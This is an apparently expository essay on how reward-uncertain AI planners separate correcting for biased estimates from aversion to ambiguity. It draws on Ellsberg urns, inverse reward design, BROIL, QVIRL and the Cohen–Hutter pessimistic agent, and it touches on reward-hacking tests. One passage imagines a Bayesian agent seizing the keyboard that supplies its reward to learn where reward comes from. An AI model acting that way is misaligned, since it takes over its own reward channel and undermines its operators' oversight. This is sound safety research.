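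Another agent scores each option at V − σ, its estimate minus its typical error. This simple penalty doesn't need a prior. The precise option scores −1.5 and the noisy option scores −3, so the agent takes the precise one. The agent loses 0.6 points of expected value because the penalty lowers every unreliable estimate, including those that are probably too low already.

If an agent applies the smooth model to its posterior, its choice depends on θ. The posterior variances are 0.2 and 0.8, so the scores are −0.8 − 0.1θ for the precise option and −0.2 − 0.4θ for the noisy one. The agent takes the noisy option if θ is below 2 and the precise one if θ is above 2. Someone who sees an agent take the precise option therefore can't tell whether it ignored its prior or used the prior and was strongly averse to ambiguity.

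### When the posterior means are equal

Suppose instead that the precise option has an estimate of 1 and the noisy option has an estimate of 4. Both posterior means are 0.8, so an agent that only shrinks its estimates is indifferent.

Under the smooth model, the precise option scores 0.8 − 0.1θ and the noisy one 0.8 − 0.4θ, so any ambiguity-averse agent takes the precise option. It would do so even if the noisy option had a higher expected value, by up to 0.3 points when θ = 1. This is the clearest test for ambiguity aversion because the agent has already removed the bias from both scores.

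The V − σ agent scores the precise option at 0.5 and the noisy one at 2, so it chooses the noisy option. This agent was too cautious when both estimates were −1, but here it is less cautious than an ambiguity-averse agent.

Subtracting a larger fixed multiple of σ doesn't fix this, because the shrinkage discount grows with the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. Subtracting 2σ instead of σ would give both options a score of 0 and match the Bayesian's indifference. But if the estimates were 2 and 8, the posterior means would again be equal, at 1.6, while the scores would be 1 for the precise option and 4 for the noisy one. The agent would then have to subtract 4σ to be indifferent.

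### When there is no bias to correct

Suppose Alice wants a parcel left at one specific door, and the robot considers the front and back doors equally likely. The right door is worth 10 points and the wrong door 0. Leaving the parcel at reception is worth 4 whichever door she wants.

| Action | Alice wants the front door | Alice wants the back door | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
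| Back door | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reception | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that maximizes expected value goes to either door, and one that follows the worst-case rule goes to reception. The averages of 5 already come from the robot's posterior, so they aren't too high, and the optimizer's curse gives the robot no reason to prefer reception. A robot that chooses reception gives up a point of expected value so that its reward doesn't depend on what Alice wants.

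A little aversion is enough to produce this choice. With the exponential function, each door's score falls below 4 once θ exceeds about 0.08. A robot that subtracts the standard deviation, which is 5 for each door, gives each door a score of 0 and also goes to reception.

But the robot could toss a coin and go to the front door on heads and the back door on tails. Whichever door Alice wants, this plan has an expected value of 5, so its worst-case score is also 5, which beats reception. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion assumption allows a lottery like this one, between two equally good actions, to be better than either action. The worst-case robot would give up to one point for the use of a coin, but a robot that maximizes expected value would give up nothing, since going straight to a door already has an expected value of 5.

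Flipping the coin only works if the robot sticks to the result. If the coin lands heads and the robot applies the worst-case rule again, it goes to reception anyway, because the front door has a worst case of 0 and reception has a worst case of 4. The coin also wouldn't help a robot that worked out the worst case separately for heads and tails and then averaged the two, because it would score the plan at 0. So whether a worst-case agent gives up expected value in this example depends on whether it can randomize and then commit to the outcome.

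### When the menu grows

Suppose the agent chooses among several noisy options, all with error variance 4, and takes the highest estimate at face value.

| Number of options | Average winning estimate | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 5.80 |

An agent that subtracts a fixed amount from raw estimates would need a different amount for each row. The V − σ agent always subtracts 2, so its forecast is about 0.5 too low with three options, 0.75 too high with ten, and 3.8 too high with a thousand. Shrinkage subtracts 80 percent of the winning estimate, which matches the average shortfall in every row.

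An ambiguity penalty doesn't have to grow with the number of options. In the smooth model, it is 0.4θ for each noisy option, whether there are three or a thousand. The penalty reflects how much the agent dislikes not knowing that option's value, and adding other options doesn't change this dislike.

A discount that grows as more actions become available isn't proof of bias correction, because some cautious rules also depend on which actions are available. For example, Savage's minimax regret rule compares each action with the best available one under each hypothesis, so adding an action can change the scores of the others.

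The table compares the agents in all four situations. The smooth-model agent applies its ambiguity aversion to the posterior. No agent can toss a coin.

| Situation | Shrinkage | V − σ | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are −1 | Noisy option | Precise option | Noisy if θ < 2, precise if θ > 2 |
| Precise estimate 1, noisy estimate 4 | Indifferent | Noisy option | Precise option |
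| Two doors and reception | Either door | Reception | Reception if θ is above about 0.08 |
| More options of the same kind | Average discount on the winner grows | Penalty stays the same | Penalty stays the same |

### Applying both by accident

An agent can both shrink its estimates and be averse to ambiguity, as in the smooth model. This becomes a problem when its designer adds a second discount without realizing that shrinkage already corrects for the optimizer's curse.

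Suppose one engineer compares the delivery robot's raw estimates with its past results, finds that the best-looking routes turn out worse than estimated, and sets the penalty of 0.015 points per unit of error variance to correct for this. Later, another engineer replaces the raw estimates with posterior means but keeps the penalty. The dirt route now scores 36.5 and the gravel route 12.

With shrinkage alone, a gravel route would need an estimate above 70 to beat the dirt route. With both discounts, it needs an estimate above 182.5. A delivery is worth only 100 points before deductions, so no gravel route could qualify. The robot would reject a gravel route with an estimate of 90, even though its posterior mean of 42 is 4 points better than the dirt route.

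The opposite mistake is to assume the penalty only makes a robot timid, and to remove it when the robot doesn't shrink its estimates. If nothing else was correcting the bias, the robot will go back to crossing gravel whenever the proxy reward for doing so is too high.

Alice can check for both mistakes by comparing the scores of chosen routes with their results. If the robot only shrinks its estimates and its prior is right, the scores and results will match on average. Under the smooth model, the results will be better than the scores by an average of θ/2 times the posterior variance. A deliberately ambiguity-averse agent should therefore keep two numbers for each action, the posterior mean for forecasting and the penalized score for choosing.

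### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Klibanoff and colleagues think that many people would stand by ambiguity-averse choices after reflection, but they say the case for treating such choices as rational is debatable. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding free information.

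A version of Ellsberg's urn with three colors shows how this happens. The urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others, each either black or white, in an unknown mixture. One ball is drawn, and an agent that follows the worst-case rule can win a dollar by betting on either "black or white" or "red or white". It bets on "black or white", because the chance of winning that bet is exactly 2/3, whereas the chance of winning the other could be as low as 1/3.

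Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent, before it bets, whether the ball is white. If it is white, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent has to choose between red and black, knowing that the ball is one of 10 red balls and between 0 and 20 black ones. The chance of red is then at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be 0, so the agent chooses red.

With the information, the agent would therefore win on red or white, and without it, on black or white. Before the draw, it values the first plan at 1/3 of a dollar and the second at 2/3, so if it foresees its own choice, it will pay up to 33 cents not to be told. An agent that considers black and white equally likely would not pay to avoid the information, because free information can never lower its expected value.

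The agent could avoid switching by sticking to its original plan. But then its choice between red and black would depend on a prize it can no longer win. Knowing that the ball isn't white, it would choose black if white would have won and red if white would have lost. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to being influenced by sunk costs. They think people make Ellsberg's choices because people have learned to be wary when someone could be manipulating the odds, and misapply this habit to an urn that isn't rigged.

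Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already found a partial solution in 2003. The worst-case rule gives consistent plans if the set of distributions is "rectangular", meaning that it includes every combination of the chances at one stage with the chances at the next. Building such a set requires the agent to know in advance what it will learn and when.

In the urn example, the chance of white is between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red if the ball isn't white is between 1/3 and 1. A rectangular set has to include every combination of the two, so the overall chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows it is exactly 1/3. With this set, the agent takes the bet that pays on red or white from the start and doesn't switch. It is now consistent, but it no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain.

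Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied to the critics in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argued that rationality also requires having reasons for one's beliefs, and that someone with no information has no reason to choose one prior over another. Admitting this can then be more rational than acting on an arbitrary prior.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a way to combine the two views. Choosing one action over another is objectively rational if the chosen action's expected value is at least as high under *every* prior in a set. It is subjectively rational if the chosen action's *lowest* expected value across the set is at least as high as the other's. If the robot's set contains every possible chance that Alice wants the front door, the objective criterion doesn't rank reception against either door. The robot still has to act, and the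 worst-case rule gives it an answer. But choosing one prior from the set and maximizing expected value would also give it an answer, and neither method contradicts a ranking that all the priors share.

The objection about information matters most for agents that plan several steps ahead and can learn along the way. A robot that makes one choice with no chance to learn first can't avoid information or abandon a plan. But a robot that could ask Alice about gravel should treat her answer as useful, and its rule for handling uncertainty would be seriously flawed if it led the robot to give up reward to avoid asking. Shrinkage doesn't raise this problem, since it is just part of maximizing expected value.

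### Pessimism within Savage's axioms

*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) summarizes the lesson of Savage's axioms as advice to adopt some probabilities and act on them even if you don't know the real ones. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2012) shows that an agent can satisfy these axioms and still think like a pessimist.

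They imagine someone who gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads when heads and tails both pay $100. If heads pays $1,000 instead, he says the chance of heads is 40 percent, and if it pays $10,000, he says 20 percent. He explains that things tend to turn out badly for him. His choices can exactly match those of an ordinary person who maximizes expected utility, even though his reasoning sounds irrational.

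To see how, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 40 points or 10, so that its expected value is 25. Instead of ranking actions by expected value, an agent could rank them by its square, here 625. For positive values, this doesn't change the order. The agent can describe the score of 625 as an average of the squared outcomes, 1,600 and 100, by using a different probability P for the better outcome:

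$$1600\,P+100\,(1-P)=625\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=0.35$$

If the better outcome were worth 20 points, P would be about 0.42, and if it were worth 100, P would be about 0.30. The agent seems to believe that a good outcome is less likely the more it is worth. But it also gives good outcomes more weight by squaring their values, and the two distortions cancel. Replacing the square with any other increasing convex function gives a similar result, while a concave one makes the agent seem optimistic.

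The same method can describe Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a bet that pays $100 is worth $50 to a person when it is on the urn with known odds, but only $25 when it is on the urn with unknown odds. One explanation is that she gives every color an even chance but is more risk-averse about the unknown urn, where x dollars are worth √x to her. Another is that she values money the same way for both urns but thinks she has only a one-in-four chance of winning a bet on the unknown one, whichever color she chooses.

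Both explanations predict the same choices. Dillenberger and colleagues apply Savage's axioms to bets with unknown odds and the ordinary expected-utility axioms to lotteries with known odds. The contradiction Ellsberg found comes from requiring one fixed set of probabilities and one utility function for all of these bets. The worst-case rule also makes an action's probabilities depend on its outcomes, but it typically violates Savage's axioms.

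So we can't infer from an agent's low probabilities for good outcomes that it makes cautious choices. We also can't always find out what it believes by testing it with known odds because, as Dillenberger and colleagues point out, a person who expects bad luck may not accept that a fair coin is fair to *him*. With a robot, Alice can at least read the program to see whether it combines a prior with an estimate or subtracts a penalty.

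### How averse are people?

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured how much people would give up to avoid unknown odds. They used decks of red, black and white cards and told people how many cards were red, but not how many were black or white. They varied the share of red cards to find the point where each person was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. They then did the same for a bet on black or white against a bet on red or white.

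Someone who considers black and white equally likely is indifferent in both comparisons when a third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse person still prefers red in the first comparison when the share of red cards is somewhat below a third, and still prefers "black or white" in the second when it is somewhat above a third. Under the most pessimistic rule, applied to every possible mixture, the person becomes indifferent at 0 in the first comparison and at one half in the second.

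Binmore and colleagues expected to find substantial ambiguity aversion, but the hypothesis that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted choices much better than the alternatives. A test rejected a model with no ambiguity aversion at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. A model with slight ambiguity aversion fit better. In that model, people followed their underlying preference 90 percent of the time when it favored the cautious choice and 80 percent of the time otherwise.

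The experimenters wondered whether their design made the unknown odds too easy to avoid. In the first two versions, a person could bet on black in one choice and on white in a matching one. Each choice was equally likely to count for money, so betting this way would work like the robot's coin. They removed the matching choices in a third version and still found little ambiguity aversion.

This is one set of experiments, and most earlier studies of Ellsberg's three-color problem found that a majority of people were ambiguity-averse. Some studies find that people prefer unknown odds when they stand to lose money. Aversion also tends to be stronger when people see a bet with unknown odds next to one with known odds.

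Distrust of the experimenter may also increase ambiguity aversion. To reduce suspicion of cheating, Binmore and colleagues counted out the red cards in front of the participants and used a shuffling machine. Briony Pulford found significantly more ambiguity aversion after drawing people's attention to possible deceit. If the experimenter might rig the deck against whatever color you choose, you are playing against an opponent, and preparing for the worst can be the best way to maximize your expected winnings.

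Someone who suspects that a deck is rigged thinks that choosing a color makes that color less likely to win. They can seem to dislike unknown odds when they are trying to estimate the odds correctly, as can someone who corrects for the optimizer's curse.

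## How much of a reward-uncertain planner's caution is bias correction?

Alice can work out how much of a planner's caution corrects an overestimate if she has three numbers for each action: the proxy estimate V, the posterior mean μ̂, and the score that the planner uses to rank the action. The action's total discount then splits into two parts:

$$V-\text{score}=(V-\hat\mu)+(\hat\mu-\text{score})$$

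The difference V − μ̂ is corrected belief, because the planner expects the action to be worth less than the proxy indicates. The difference μ̂ − score is aversion, which the planner subtracts even though it doesn't expect the action to be worth any less than μ̂. When the second engineer added shrinkage but kept the old penalty, shrinkage lowered the gravel route's score from 60 to 36 and the penalty lowered it to 12, so corrected belief and aversion each accounted for 24 points of the 48-point discount.

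Corrected belief covers more than the optimizer's curse, because it also includes any bias that the planner knows the proxy has. If estimates for some kind of route run too high by b on average, the planner should subtract b and then shrink what is left:

$$V-\hat\mu=b+(1-k)(V-b-m)$$

Suppose estimates for gravel routes run b = 10 points too high. With V = 60, m = 30 and k = 0.2, the total correction is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 points. Ten of these points come from knowing that the proxy omits something, and the other 16 come from shrinkage. To measure b, Alice has to send the robot along randomly chosen gravel routes, because selection also biases the estimates for routes the robot chooses itself.

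### A shortcut over unpriced terrain

Suppose a shortcut saves the robot 2 points compared with the usual road, which counts as 0. The shortcut crosses terrain that the proxy leaves out, and crossing it is really worth either +10 or −10. The proxy scores the shortcut at 2, but its true value is 12 or −8. A worst-case planner scores it at −8 and stays on the road. Its discount is 10 points however likely the harm is, but the share of that discount that is bias correction depends on the likelihood.

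| Chance of harm | Posterior mean | Corrected belief | Aversion | Posterior-mean planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | −4 | 14 | Takes the shortcut |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 10 | Takes the shortcut |
| 70% | −2 | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| 90% | −6 | 8 | 2 | Refuses |

At even odds, all of the worst-case planner's caution is aversion. At 70 percent, aversion still makes up most of the discount, but it no longer affects the choice, since a planner that used only the posterior mean would refuse too. So Alice can't tell from the size of the aversion whether it changed what the robot did. She also needs to know what a posterior-mean planner would have done.

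The 4 points of corrected belief at 70 percent come from an asymmetric prior, which assigns more probability to harm than to benefit from terrain the proxy reward doesn't cover. They are unrelated to selection, since the planner would subtract them even if the shortcut were the only route it had evaluated.

Alice could get such a prior from her own revisions. If she has had to add 20 terrains to the reward function after launch, and 14 of them needed a penalty, then 70 percent is a reasonable starting point for the next one. She can't get the number from the proxy if she wrote it without the new terrain in mind. The model of proxies in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent operates. A robot in that model can't treat a missing gravel penalty as evidence that there is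 no gravel ahead.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a planner that infers a posterior over reward functions from the proxy, then plans for the worst case among samples from that posterior.

For the inference, write Φ̃ for the feature totals that a robot following the proxy would run up in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes this proxy is proportional to

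$$\exp(\eta\, w\cdot\tilde\Phi)$$

where η measures how good she is at designing rewards. To turn this into a probability, the robot has to divide by the same quantity summed over every proxy she could have written, and each of those requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over possible paths instead, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the proxy's training behavior η times.

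To plan, the robot samples several sets of weights from the posterior and looks for the path with the best worst-case reward across them. It can use one worst set of weights for the whole path or a different one at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and worked much better in the researchers' tests. They suspect this is because the whole-path version needs a single sample that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward, and a limited number of samples may not include one.

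The test world, Lavaland, is a grid with dirt, grass and targets. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of the test map is lava. In the simpler versions, the robot has a feature that detects lava, although the designer never considered lava. In the harder versions, the robot sees only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer either fits a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain, or trains a classifier and attaches rewards to its labels. The outcome measured is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

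The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. All methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because it sometimes labeled lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the rates only as bars in a chart, and the literal robot was the only baseline. In an appendix, they mention planning with the posterior mean but set it aside because it ignores the spread of the posterior, and they don't report testing it. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of corrected belief and risk aversion, and the two can't be separated using the published data.

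As with gravel, the proxy in the simplest version provides no evidence about lava, so the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior. If the prior was symmetric around zero, a posterior-mean planner would assign lava an expected reward of zero and cross it whenever that shortened the trip, so all of the avoidance would be due to risk aversion. If the prior leaned toward harm, part of the avoidance would be due to the corrected belief that lava is harmful on average.

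Belief plays a larger role in the version designed to test reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, the weights used in the harder versions, and the proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as a target, so it scores a lava square at 1. If the robot considers each sensor equally likely to be the one that matters, the square has a posterior mean of 0.4 and a worst case of −0.2. Correcting the belief lowers the score by 0.6, and aversion lowers it by another 0.6. A posterior-mean planner would prefer a real target at the same distance, but it might settle for the lava if the real target were much farther away.

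### How much aversion does the worst-case rule add?

The amount of aversion in a worst-case planner like this one depends on details that have little to do with what the designer wants, such as the number of samples. If the posterior gives a harmful reward function a probability of 1 percent, a set of 50 samples will include it about 39 percent of the time, and a set of 500 more than 99 percent of the time. A robot that uses more computing power to draw more samples will therefore refuse more shortcuts, even if its posterior is the same.

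Another is the reference point. Changing it adds the same number to every action's reward under each sampled reward function, but that number can differ between functions. This can change which action has the best worst case, though not which has the highest mean. In the shortcut example, the usual road counted as 0 and the shortcut's worst case was −8, so the robot took the road under the worst-case rule. If the shortcut counts as 0 instead, the road is worth −12 if the terrain is good and 8 if it is bad. Its worst case is then −12, so the robot takes the shortcut. At even odds, the posterior mean favors the shortcut by 2 points with either reference point.

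Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, the feature totals from training, and a measure of how much reward was available on all paths. The training totals worked best, probably because the test map usually had a path much like those in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines the proxies into one posterior. The robot maximizes expected reward under that posterior, and the paper acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty during planning. By the accounting rule, any discount this robot applies counts as bias correction.

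### Bayesian robust optimization

Some planners have a setting for aversion, which makes the split easy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider agents that infer rewards from demonstrations. Their method, BROIL, scores a policy by

$$\lambda\,E[\mu]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}[\mu]$$

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is here a policy's average return over the few percent of reward functions under which it does worst. The agent maximizes the posterior mean when λ = 1 and CVaR when λ = 0. The aversion for any policy is therefore (1 − λ) times the gap between its mean and its CVaR. In the shortcut example at even odds, the mean is 2 and the CVaR is −8, so the robot takes the shortcut if λ is above 0.8.

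Brown and colleagues choose λ according to what is at stake. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. This is a reason for risk aversion, since it doesn't depend on the estimates being too high.

To find the best policy, the method draws reward functions from the posterior and describes each policy by its expected frequency of taking each action in each state. A policy's return under a sampled reward function is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the whole problem is a linear program that a computer can solve quickly.

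The first test used a factory machine that passes through four stages of wear. At each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. The agent had no demonstrations, only 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior, and its CVaR covered the worst 1 percent.

The posterior-mean planner never repaired the machine. With λ = 0, the agent sometimes repaired it at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. The agent had no proxy to correct, so all its repairs came from aversion. According to the paper's charts, the cautious policies had slightly lower expected returns but did much better in the worst cases.

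This planner may itself need a bias correction. It estimates each policy's CVaR from the worst 1 percent of 2,000 samples, which is only 20 reward functions, and picks the policy with the best estimate. The optimizer's curse applies here too, so the chosen policy's true CVaR is likely to be worse than its estimate.

The other test used a grid of white and red squares with unknown rewards. A single demonstration reached the exit using only white squares, so it didn't show whether an agent starting in the top right should take a shortcut across red. The posterior-mean planner took the shortcut. An agent that maximized only the CVaR of its own return also crossed one red square, because some of the likely reward functions penalized white squares too, and a long detour over white would then add up to a large penalty. It avoided red completely only when Brown and colleagues scored its return relative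 to the demonstrator's, which makes any departure from the demonstration look riskier.

In both tests, the posterior-mean planner took risks, and the caution came from risk aversion. But the researchers designed these problems to have large differences in risk, and on the grid they judged the policies by the posterior, without fixing a true reward. The results can't show whether the posterior mean was too high. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous problems where the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the world, so λ can also be used there to separate caution due to beliefs from caution due to risk aversion.

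### A test against true rewards

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of planner against known true rewards. Their method, QVIRL, learns a normal distribution for the value of each action, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterward. It then derives a distribution over rewards from these value distributions. This requires much less computation than the usual approach, which has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function.

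In a small example that closely resembles the shortcut, the agent knows the reward of every square except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The one demonstration it sees would make sense whether crossing the unknown square or going around it was better. The posterior-mean planner values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. A planner that subtracts two standard deviations values crossing at 2.7, so it goes around. The 5.3-point discount that changes the choice is aversion.

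The larger experiment used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. One planner maximized the posterior mean and the other maximized the CVaR for the worst 10 percent of cases. Bajgar and colleagues tried both planners with three methods: QVIRL, an older fast method called AVRIL, and a slow sampling method that they treat as giving the true posterior. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns use the sampled posterior for every planner. Standard errors are about 1 to 5 points.

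| Posterior used for planning | Planner | True return | Expected return | Worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Sampled | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the sampled posterior, aversion lowered expected return by about 4 points and made no detectable difference to true return. With QVIRL's posterior, it lowered expected return by 17 points and true return by perhaps 4, though the drop in true return could be chance. The experiment did not include a planner that uses a single uncorrected reward estimate, so it measures the effect of aversion but not the effect of correcting the belief.

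AVRIL's results are very different. Its posterior was overconfident, with 90 percent intervals that contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time. Planning with its mean did worse than acting at random, and adding aversion raised the true return by 59 points. The accounting rule attributes this gain to aversion because it uses the agent's own posterior mean. But that mean was wrong, and the caution made up for the error as a better belief would have. Alice can therefore trust the split between bias correction and aversion only as far as she trusts the posterior.

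Even the sampled posterior may be too optimistic. It implies an average return of 112 for its own mean planner, which actually got 75. Some of this gap could come from scaling each grid's returns by that grid's true best score. The prior probably contributes too. The tenth of squares with the highest rewards end the episode, but the prior gives every square the same reward distribution. The planner would then overrate squares where it could stay and keep collecting reward.

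*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tries to minimize the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward over the states the agent visits, by learning less from states where the gap is probably large. An absolute gap is the same whether the proxy is 10 points too high or too low, so an agent that fully met this goal would avoid both kinds of state. An agent that corrected its beliefs would avoid the overrated states but seek out the underrated ones.

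### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the worst-case rule to whole models of the world, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. The agent has a prior over these models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
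2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return among the models it kept.
3. It estimates how well a mentor, such as a human, would do, using one model of the world and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. If this beats its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if that return is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true world is among the models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor picks by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

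Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened and isn't too complex to detect, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No past observation can count against this model, so its probability relative to the true model stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent always includes it among the models it considers. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

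Suppose the agent has only two models left, and assigns 99 percent of its belief to the true world and 1 percent to a world where the event ends all reward. Causing the event would return 0.9 in the true world, and the best alternative would return 0.5 in both. The posterior mean for causing the event is 0.891, so a posterior-mean planner causes it. With β = 0.995, the pessimistic agent scores it at zero. Of the 0.9 discount, 0.009 comes from correcting the agent's belief and 0.891, or 99 percent, comes from aversion.

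This is typical of the guarantee, which has to hold however little the agent believes in the disaster. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the disaster model's probability divided by the true model's. If both are 1 percent, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.999999. The guarantee also covers good events. An agent this pessimistic would probably never be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

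The paper has proofs but no experiments, so it offers no data for separating bias correction from the rest of the agent's caution. With β set to zero, the agent would follow only its most probable model, so it wouldn't be a posterior-mean planner. BROIL's λ, however, can be set to produce one.

Cohen and Hutter informally compare their pessimistic agent with an ordinary Bayesian one. Both are unsure whether reward comes from satisfying the operators or from the number typed at a keyboard. The Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard once to find out. The pessimistic agent wouldn't try, because seizing the keyboard earns little if reward depends on satisfaction. Part of the difference between the agents is the value of this experiment, which neither term of the accounting rule isolates when the agent can learn from its rewards.

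### Can expected value be cautious by itself?

Whether the posterior-mean planner is as reckless as it looks in all these comparisons depends on its reward functions. Stuart Armstrong argues that optimizing hard for a best guess can be optimal, and that people fear it because they know things about their values that the usual examples leave out.

He imagines a robot that is 50.1 percent sure its designer wants it on the left-hand square and 49.9 percent sure she wants it on the right-hand one. Each turn on the correct square is worth 1, and every other turn is worth 0. The robot should go left and stay there, since moving back and forth wastes turns. Before anyone knew which side would get the higher probability, even a designer who wanted the right-hand square would have approved of the rule that the robot should go to the more probable square and stay there.

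The answer changes if each extra turn on a square is worth less than the last. Suppose x turns on the correct square are worth √x, and the robot has 100 turns. Staying left is worth 5.01 on average, while the best plan, about 50 turns on each side, is worth 7.07. Even with returns that diminish much more slowly, Armstrong finds that the robot never abandons either square for good.

The robot may also choose a compromise, such as an added square worth 0.7 per turn if the designer wants left and 0.5 if she wants right. This square's average is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so a planner that only maximizes expected value will move there. Under the accounting rule, this choice shows no aversion, although it looks like hedging.

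Armstrong thinks human values resemble these cases. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, and two small changes that cancel out may do great harm if both are made a million times larger. If values are this fragile, the possible loss from terrain of unknown value can be much larger than the possible gain. Suppose the terrain on the shortcut is worth +10 or −30 at even odds. The posterior mean is then 2 + 5 − 15 = −8, the same score the worst-case planner gave the original shortcut. The discount is again 10 points, but this time all of it is bias correction.

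Maximizing expected value doesn't always make a planner cautious. If a square is worth 1.5 to a designer who wants left and −0.1 to one who wants right, the 50.1 percent robot will go there, although this might make her worse off. A planner can also neglect the most probable reward function because another is easier to satisfy. If it can earn either 1 point per turn under a function with a probability of 70 percent or 20 points per turn under one with a probability of 10 percent, it will pursue the 20 points, because the expected score per turn is 2 instead of 0.7. Armstrong suggests putting the reward functions on a common scale first, but concedes that every way of doing so introduces some distortion.

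Diminishing returns are the same as risk aversion when only one good is involved. If someone values x dollars at √x, for example, she is risk-averse because the curve affects her choices only when she gambles. The robot that splits its turns is risk-averse in the same sense if we count turns instead of points.

With several goods, the curve affects choices even when nothing is uncertain. Someone who values fun and friendship each at the square root of its amount prefers 50 units of each to 100 units of one and none of the other, because √50 + √50 is about 14.1 and √100 is 10. By contrast, the smooth model applies its function φ to the total, and because φ always rises, it never changes a choice between two sure totals.

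Alice can use this to decide where caution belongs. If she would still want the mixed outcome if she knew what each option would bring, diminishing returns are part of what she values. The reward function should include them, and the posterior mean will then reflect them without a further penalty. If the curve matters only when she faces a gamble, she has to decide how much risk she wants the robot to take.

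## What happens when learned rewards are penalized for uncertainty?

Suppose Alice gives the robot a log of past deliveries and allows no more trial runs. The log covers some routes hundreds of times and others only once. Many researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which studies this kind of problem, recommend pessimism. They subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, using a larger penalty where there is less data, and choose the action with the highest remaining score. Developers of language models have tried the same penalty on learned reward models. The penalty often improves results in both fields, but that alone doesn't show whether it corrects a bias or expresses an aversion to uncertainty.

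### One overestimate can ruin the choice

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much true value an agent can lose by trusting its estimates. Write i for the action with the highest estimate and j for the truly best action, as before. The loss μ_j − μ_i is the agent's regret, and

$$\mu_j-\mu_i\;\le\;\min_x\Big[(\mu_j-\mu_x)+(\mu_x-V_x)\Big]+\max_x\,(V_x-\mu_x)$$

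The first bracket is how much worse action x is than the best action, and the second is how far the estimate of x falls below its true value. Their sum has to be small for only one action, so a single good action with a decent estimate is enough to keep this term small. The last term is the largest overestimate across all actions, so it is small only if the agent overestimates *no* action by much.

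The two brackets add up to μ_j − V_x. Since the agent chose i for its high estimate, V_i is at least V_x, so μ_j − V_i is at most μ_j − V_x. Adding the overestimate of i, which can't exceed the largest overestimate, gives the bound.

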